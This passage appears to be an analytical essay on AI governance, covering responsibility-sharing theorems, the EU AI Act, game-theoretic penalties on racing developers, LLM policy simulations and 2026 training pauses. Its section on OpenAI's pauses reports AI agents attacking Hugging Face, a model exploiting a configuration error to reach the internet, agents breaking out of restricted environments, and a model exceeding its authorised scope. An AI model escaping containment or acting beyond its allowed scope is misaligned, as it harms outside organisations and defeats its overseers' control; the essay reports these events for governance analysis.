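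Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim a stronger result for groups in which people and AI agents act together. They require any division of responsibility for an outcome to meet four conditions:

- Only those who causally affected the outcome bear responsibility.
- Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which that person or agent could foresee the outcome, given its own action and what it knew.
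- At least one share exceeds some minimum.
- The shares add up to 1.

Their theorem concerns feedback loops that include at least one person and one AI agent, for example when a physician's corrections change what a diagnostic system recommends next. An agent's autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, which measure how often it acts in ways its supervisor would not approve and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest autonomy among the AI agents in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee the loop's outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ.

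In a loop of k members, the shares add up to at most k(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever Λ is above 1 − 1/k. With three members, this threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, no share can exceed 0.3, so the three shares total at most 0.9 and at least 10% of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Audits would not help unless they also reduced the agents' autonomy. If the theorem held, it would strongly support judging governance by outcomes, because no division of responsibility among individuals could cover what highly autonomous agents do in such loops.

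The proof has a gap, however. Autonomous agents are hard to predict, so knowing about them adds little to a forecast, but the forecast can still be confident. If a loop produces some minor error on nine days out of ten whatever its members do, each member can foresee an error with probability 0.9, even if Λ is close to 1. The foreseeability limit can also make the conditions fail for rare events, even without any AI agents. If each of three members saw a 5% chance of an accident, their shares could add up to at most 0.15. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that responsibility is always divisible below the threshold, but they assume that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, which excludes such cases.

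The proof also requires that nobody outside the loop can affect the outcome. A government that can shut the system down does affect the outcome and could bear part of the responsibility. Even the paper's hospital example has an AI agent outside the loop that influences one inside it. The 3,000 simulated groups do not settle these doubts, since Tibebu and Shemtaga computed the results from the theorem's formulas. They describe the simulations as a check of internal consistency and have not measured autonomy in any real system.

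They also acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if only the group as a whole must have caused the outcome. Courts already do something similar with joint and several liability, which makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. A legislature could apply it to developers whose systems cause a disaster together, provided that the developers can pay and a court has jurisdiction over them.

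### How law and experts divide responsibility

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A company that provides a general-purpose model must document it and, if the model carries systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk. A company that builds a high-risk system, perhaps on someone else's model, must manage the system's risks and show that it meets the Act's requirements. The deployer, which uses the system, must follow the instructions and assign people to oversee it. The EU has delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

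*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that this division suits conventional systems better than AI agents, which can act over long periods with little supervision. The Act is based on the assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when a company deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each party has a distinct role. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, so many of its duties may not apply to them.

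Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that ran an office vending machine for Anthropic. It sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them. A later version lost more than $1,000 at the offices of the Wall Street Journal. These losses built up over many small decisions, not from any single output. In a more serious case, the model's provider, the system's builder and the deployer could each blame the others. Gardhouse and colleagues think that requiring providers to disclose information does not adequately solve this. The three roles also leave a gap across the whole market, because each company answers for its own model or system and none answers for their combined effect.

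Specialists assign responsibility in a broadly similar way. Saeri and colleagues surveyed participants from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds and can change their answers. For each of 24 risks, participants who knew about the risk rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). The rating combined an actor's obligation to act, its capability and its causal influence.

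| Actor | Typical median responsibility | Typical median vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 4–5 | 3–4 |
| Affected members of the public | 2–3 | 4–5 |

Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received medians of 4 to 5 for responsibility. Users were about as vulnerable as the wider public. One participant wrote that "upstream" actors should carry most of the responsibility, and compared them to social media platforms.

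Infrastructure providers, which supply computing power or data, received comparatively low responsibility ratings and were among the least vulnerable. The low responsibility ratings contrast with the running example, in which K can stop B1 on its own and has as much power as government B. The survey put sellers of data in the same category as providers of computing power, which may have lowered the rating. It also did not distinguish who could act from who should, so a low score does not mean that participants thought chip suppliers were powerless.

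Saeri and colleagues warn that when many actors share a responsibility, it can become an "accountability sink" for which nobody takes responsibility. They also see a risk that developers and governments will weaken together, because competition discourages developers from taking precautions and tempts them to lobby for looser rules. Both failing would be worse than one failing, since both are usually given a duty so that each can make up for the other.

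These results are evidence of what specialists think is fair and feasible, but they do not test whether the division works. Europe and North America supplied 79% of the participants, and people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than other experts. Saeri and colleagues also think disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, which more data will not resolve.

### Charging everyone for the total

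Joint results also create an incentive problem. If nobody can tell who caused a bad result, nobody can know whom to punish. In "Moral Hazard in Teams" (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström studied teams in which outsiders see only the members' joint output. If the members divide all of the output among themselves, at least one has a reason to shirk, because each bears the full burden of its own effort but receives only part of what that effort adds. Holmström showed that penalties on the whole team can solve this if an outsider collects them.

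In 1988, Kathleen Segerson applied similar reasoning to pollution from scattered sources such as farms. A regulator may be able to measure the pollution in a river without knowing which farm it came from. Segerson proposed making each polluter's payment depend on the total pollution.

Both ideas fit the additive game if an inspector can count the developers that race, perhaps from total chip use, but cannot identify them. Each developer gains 2.5 by racing, and each racer lowers every developer's payoff by 1. Suppose every developer also pays 1.6 for each developer that races, including itself.

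| Other developers racing | Payoff from restraint | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.1 |
| One | −2.6 | −2.7 |
| Two | −5.2 | −5.3 |

Restraint is now better by 0.1 whatever the others do, so all three hold back and nobody pays the charge. Any charge above 1.5 has this effect and satisfies the strict test of implementation theory, because the only equilibrium is the safe one.

A fixed penalty for a bad outcome is less reliable. If each developer paid 2 whenever at least one of them raced, nobody would want to be the first to race. But once another developer was racing, the penalty would be due anyway, and a developer would again gain 1.5 by joining in. The game would have a second equilibrium in which all three race and get −2.5 each, compared with −0.5 without a penalty. To prevent this, the penalty has to rise with each additional racer.

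The money also has to leave the group. If the developers shared the proceeds equally, each would get back what it had paid and the charge would have no effect. Unequal shares would not help if they depended only on the number of racers. To deter all three developers, one more racer would have to cost each of them more than 1.5, or more than 4.5 in total, but payments among the three always add up to zero. An outside collector solves this problem, but it earns 4.8 from each developer that races, so it could profit by secretly paying one of them 0.2 to race. The collector therefore has to be an actor that values safety more than the revenue.

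Charging for the total also punishes developers for what others do. If B1 raced anyway, A1 and A2 would each pay 1.6 despite holding back, and some careful developers might go out of business. Where an inspector can identify the racers, fining only them is fairer and equally effective. The charge must depend on racing that someone can measure before a catastrophe, because afterward there may be nobody left to collect it or no company able to pay.

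Even when the problem is defined by its outcome, someone needs the binding power to levy the charge. Government A can collect from A1 and A2 but not from B1. Government B could collect from B1, or K could add the charge to the price of B1's chips. The partners would then be governments A and B, or government A and K, which are two of the minimal sufficient coalitions. The three developers could instead sign a contract that makes each of them pay, and each would prefer the safe outcome to an open race. But B1 could stop paying unless a court in country B enforced the contract. If nobody can collect from B1, it gains 1.5 by racing while A1 and A2 hold back.

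## Do the models predict what actors do?

A charge of 1.6 for each racing developer stops the race only if racing is worth about 2.5 to a developer. The 2.5 is an assumption, as is every other payoff in the example. Nobody can observe an actor's payoffs directly, so researchers infer them from what actors do, or from what people and language models do when they play the actors' roles.

Actors' real behavior is the most relevant evidence, but each event happens only once, several causes usually act together, and most information about companies' motives comes from the companies themselves. Games with human players can repeat a situation with different people, though the players have nothing at stake and the designers decide which moves are allowed. Simulations with language models are quick to run. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024), a language model played all the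 participants in an exercise on responding to an AI incident. The simulation took under a minute, compared with 20 minutes or more for a small group of people. But language models learn from text about how actors have behaved, so a simulation of a past event may just repeat what the model has read about it.

These explanations can also be circular. When a developer pauses, a modeller can always choose payoffs that make pausing its best reply. Those payoffs explain the pause only if they also predict something else, such as how long it will last or whether it depends on what rivals do.

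### Checking simulated actors against the record

Le and colleagues built GPS-Bench to compare simulated policy responses with real ones. It contains 1,233 laws, regulations and other policy documents. For 679 cases, people recorded which actors a measure affected, what those actors did and whether the measure helped or harmed them. A language model labelled another 4,235 cases, mainly for training. The main tests use measures from 2024 onwards, and any training uses earlier ones.

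The researchers compared a single model that sees the whole measure and all the actors with separate agents that each play one actor. The table gives results for models without special training, except that the agents in the last row saw each actor's past actions. A perfect score is 1.

| What the simulation predicts | Simple baseline | One model sees everything | One agent per actor |
|---|---|---|---|
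| Whether a measure passes | 0.86 | 0.80, or 0.89 with earlier events | not comparable |
| Which actors it affects | about 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Whether it helps or harms each actor | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| What each actor publicly does | 0.12 | not tested | 0.25 |

A baseline that uses only the jurisdiction predicts whether a bill passes better than a model that reads a summary of the bill. For predicting which actors a measure affects, the baseline is the approximate score from naming every actor every time. Separate agents barely improve on it, because an agent that considers only its own interests tends to label every measure as affecting it. Three rounds of messages between agents raised the score for predicting whether a measure helps or harms an actor from 0.65 to 0.70, still below the single model's score.

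The last row matters most for game theory, which is about what actors choose. The best score is twice the baseline but still low. The model with that score got 0.24 in a similar test. Actors took no public action in just over half of the cases in that test, and the model recognised only 1% of these. That is a serious weakness for models of governance, since inaction often decides the result, as when A1 races and government A does nothing to stop it.

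Records of past behaviour improved predictions more reliably than descriptions of actors' interests. Describing each actor's interests raised one model's score for predicting help or harm from 0.64 to 0.70 but lowered another's from 0.61 to 0.45. When the researchers added examples from earlier measures, all three models tested scored between 0.70 and 0.74. On a larger set with partly machine-made labels, a small model trained on the record scored 0.85, while two larger models without that training scored 0.56 and 0.67.

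Some of this accuracy may come from memorized outcomes. When the researchers asked directly, GPT-3.5 correctly gave four of six outcomes from 2023 or later, although its training data should end in September 2021. A newer model gave all six correctly.

### Coalitions among simulated actors

Le and colleagues also let agents propose joint actions to partners of their choice, without seeing what others had proposed to them. Across 15 measures, 47 agents made 74 proposals to 31 partners. Fourteen of the proposals matched, forming seven coalitions. In one, Nvidia and Microsoft each offered to work with the other on a US programme that gives researchers computing power. Both companies did contribute to the programme, Nvidia with $30 million and Microsoft with $20 million. But the simulation got the form of their cooperation wrong, since they were two of six companies that made separate commitments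 to the government, and there is no record of an agreement between them.

A second experiment used 13 agents to represent governments, companies and others with a stake in the US chip export controls of October 2022. At first, the agents could only argue. Over ten rounds, 1 of 370 arguments changed an agent's position when the agents used one language model, and 13 of 390 did when they used another. The agents' positions followed commercial interests more than nationality, and chipmakers and AI developers on both sides wanted looser limits.

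The pattern changed when the agents could commit to joint projects. They formed 77 coalitions in six rounds, and none included both an American and a Chinese actor. They planned rival projects, such as a factory in Arizona that excluded China and a $50 billion Chinese chip fund. When the researchers required each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both American and Chinese actors. Those agreements covered less advanced chips, joint research on older technology and an end to trade retaliation in return for market access, but none offered the most advanced chips.

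In their main text, Le and colleagues interpret the first result as showing that the division between blocs is a strong default that an instruction can override, but in their appendix they say that the agents prefer not to cross it. The evidence fits the first, more cautious interpretation better. The agents had no explicit payoffs, so we can't tell what they would have lost by crossing, and the language models had training data up to about 2024, which probably described how the two blocs responded to the controls. The United States and China did cross the division in September 2026, when they agreed to a regular dialogue on AI, though they have not agreed to limit frontier development either.

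If coalitions across that line were impossible, four of the six minimal sufficient coalitions in the running example would disappear, leaving only government A with K, and A1 and A2 with K. The chip supplier, K, would then be a veto player, so it is important to know whether the division comes from the actors or from the simulation.

### When the role matters more than the payoffs

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tested whether language models follow payoffs. Four agents played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen, and each chose between two actions, such as polluting or producing cleanly. In 41 of the 53 invented scenarios, it was an equilibrium for all four to choose the green option, while in the other 12 the equilibrium was for all four to choose the harmful one, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

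The researchers varied whether the agents received a persona (a description of their role's motives) and whether they saw the payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices. Each model played each scenario five times per condition. With personas, agents almost never reached the harmful equilibrium, even when they could see that the payoffs favored it. The table shows how often agents without personas reached an equilibrium. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

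| Model | Harmful scenarios, payoffs shown | Green scenarios, payoffs hidden | Green scenarios, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | 90% | 96% | 17% |
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 96% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 98% | 50% |
| Llama 8B | 0% | 98% | 93% |

Removing the personas without showing the payoffs did not produce the harmful equilibrium in any model. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that the Qwen models respond to payoffs when they have no persona. The last column casts some doubt on this, because if Qwen 32B had been working out its best replies, showing it the payoffs should not have made it miss the green equilibrium so often. It may have chosen actions that looked selfish, or failed to process a table of 64 numbers.

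The experiment is also limited because it used small models and a single round of play, with only 60 runs per condition in the harmful scenarios. A larger model might handle payoffs better, but wording mattered for all four models. Seven versions of the personas, with the same payoffs, produced more than two different outcomes per scenario on average.

Agents in a simulated governance game can cooperate because the designer described them as a responsible government or a worried citizen. One way to check for this is to keep the descriptions and change the game. Racing is always the best reply in the additive game, so if agents playing A1, A2 and B1 hold back in both that game and the weakest-link game, they cannot be responding to the payoffs. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, which has language models play users, developers and regulators, needs the same check.

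### Games with human players

The most detailed published record of people playing out an AI race comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which teams represent governments and AI companies. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes the role-playing sessions it grew out of, in which players took roles such as the chief executives of Alphabet and Tencent. Those sessions included a "world chaos" score, which rose as AI made the world less stable.

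*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what the three main facilitators learned from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies usually raced. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Alliances typically followed national lines, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Cooperation was hard to achieve and usually top-down, through nationalisation or partnerships between governments and companies. Deception was common even after players agreed to slow down.

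Some of these patterns support assumptions in the race models. Deception matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a developer can race in secret, and the need for intervention from above fits games in which no developer restrains itself. Other patterns challenge the models. Teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, whereas Armstrong and Roussel assume a single winner. Disruptions to chip supplies slowed progress without stopping it, which suggests that the running example gives K too much power.

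These results are the facilitators' recollections, which an independent expert collected through structured questions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe most patterns with words such as "often" and "typically", so readers cannot tell in how many of the 43 games companies raced. The designers also meant the game to make players aware of catastrophic risks, and they built it around a race, so it is better evidence of how people behave once a race has begun than of whether one will begin.

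The game predicted some of what happened in 2026. The facilitators found that governments in the game were slow and mostly reacted to events. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, there were still no new laws or real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing. But little in the game suggested that companies would ask for limits or stop their own training.

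### OpenAI's pauses

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in July by employees of frontier developers, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Within weeks, OpenAI slowed down alone twice.

OpenAI's August pause in training powerful models lasted two weeks and followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, a Russian news report, adds that the largest planned training run stayed on hold while smaller training and tests continued. OpenAI also expanded monitoring of its strongest models and expected the monitoring to use about 20% as much computing power as the models themselves.

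In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and blocked internet access before it resumed training. It also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters (2026), *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

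These decisions contradict the additive game, in which racing is always the best choice. Several changes to the payoffs could explain them, and each change implies different times at which a developer would pause and resume.

| Explanation | When a developer pauses | When it resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to itself | It finds that it cannot control its own systems | It has repaired them, whatever rivals do |
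| Shared risk | It trusts rivals to hold back too | A rival races |
| Liability | It could have to pay for harm to outsiders | It can no longer reach outsiders |
| Reputation | Customers, recruits or the public are watching | Attention fades |
| Expected regulation | A rule seems close | The rule arrives or looks unlikely |

The timing best fits a developer pausing because of danger to itself. Both pauses followed a failure of control at OpenAI, and the company tied its restart on 1 October to repairs. Rivals did not stop in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the second pause. The additive game can produce this pattern if the harm a developer does to itself varies. If a known flaw temporarily raises that harm from 1 to 3, racing gives a developer 0.5 less than restraint whatever its rivals do, so it pauses. It races again once repairs bring the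 harm back to 1.

Liability explains the pause nearly as well. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Each could have a claim, and barring internet access protects outsiders as well as the company. A case where a model was dangerous only inside the company would separate the two explanations, because if OpenAI paused then too, liability to outsiders could not be the reason.

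Expected regulation was most plausible as an explanation for companies slowing down in August. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the frontier to a motor race under a caution flag, with no formal agreement to slow down. He pointed to a White House plan to vet frontier models before release and to a proposed standards body that would test them. A company that expects such checks has less to gain from training a model it may not be allowed to sell. But OpenAI paused again in September despite the president's opposition to restrictions.

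Reputation explains why a company would publicize a pause better than it explains the pause itself, because a company gets no credit for a pause that nobody knows about. Reputation may still affect how long the pause lasts, since a second escape soon after the restart would look worse than the first.

The race models differ in how easily they allow a developer to pause alone. In Roussel's model, a frontrunner may pause while the laggard races, but each state chooses only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can change speed at any time, and the leader slows down alone if the danger is high enough. Armstrong's teams choose a level of safety, which naturally represents permanent demands on resources, such as the extra computing power for monitoring. A model in which developers can only race or hold back would count OpenAI's August pause as one or the other, although the company was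 doing some of both.

An 11-day pause is also weak evidence about a race that may last years. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. An 11-day pause would use up about an eighth of a three-month lead.

A commenter on the same post explains why a worried developer might still reject a permanent stop. Suppose the developer thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if it leads and 60% if a rival does. If it has an even chance of leading, the chance of a good result is 70%. A pause that raises the 80% to 82% is worthwhile only if it lowers the developer's chance of leading by less than about 4.5 percentage points. Developers that reason this way would take short pauses and avoid long ones, even if they sincerely feared a catastrophe.

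### Anthropic's delay and the response

The next test began in November, when Amodei announced on the 30th that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He attributed the delay to higher standards for security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match its developer's intentions) and said that no incident had caused it.

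Danger that a developer discovers through its own failures therefore explains this delay less well than it explains OpenAI's. A desire to protect a lead might explain it better. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, reports that Anthropic's stock market listing documents, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and given theft of model weights as the reason. Theft would help rivals catch up, so better security serves Anthropic's commercial interest as well as the public's.

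The size of the sacrifice is hard to establish. Smaller experiments continue, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) says they will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic also released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Outsiders have seen neither the original schedule nor proof of the delay. Tech Trenches still believes Anthropic rescheduled something, because a false statement in a listing document carries legal risk. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests Anthropic may simply have finished one round of pretraining and be using its computing power for later stages.

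The company's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement and 16% over the day, according to a longer Chinese version of the article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. A large index also added the shares that day, which forced some funds to buy them, so the rise does not measure what investors thought of the delay. The same article cites the journalist Reed Albergotti's view that slower progress suits the companies because each more capable model costs more to build. If he is right, racing is worth less to a developer than the game-theoretic models assume, and restraint is easier to explain.

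Earlier in the year, Anthropic may have given up more. Tech Trenches recounts that the company held back Mythos from February to June, and that Amodei later said it had probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so. Anthropic seems to have acted like a leader with room to be careful, as in Armstrong's model.

So far, rivals have been quicker to endorse one another's calls for a slowdown than to match one another's delays. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September. When Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI responded within hours by proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which developers could raise as safety methods improved. According to UA.News, OpenAI did not specify what would happen to a company that broke the limits. OpenAI has also asked members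 of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, so the threat of competition law matters in practice as well as in the models.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's example works in both directions. By racing in order to lead on safety, it encourages others to copy its practices and also to race. Amodei concedes that a company can influence rivals without being in front, which weakens the case for trying to stay there.

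Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. If a rival has moved ahead by then, the decision will be a stronger test of the race models than OpenAI's 11 days were, because waiting for the repairs will conflict with keeping up with the rival.
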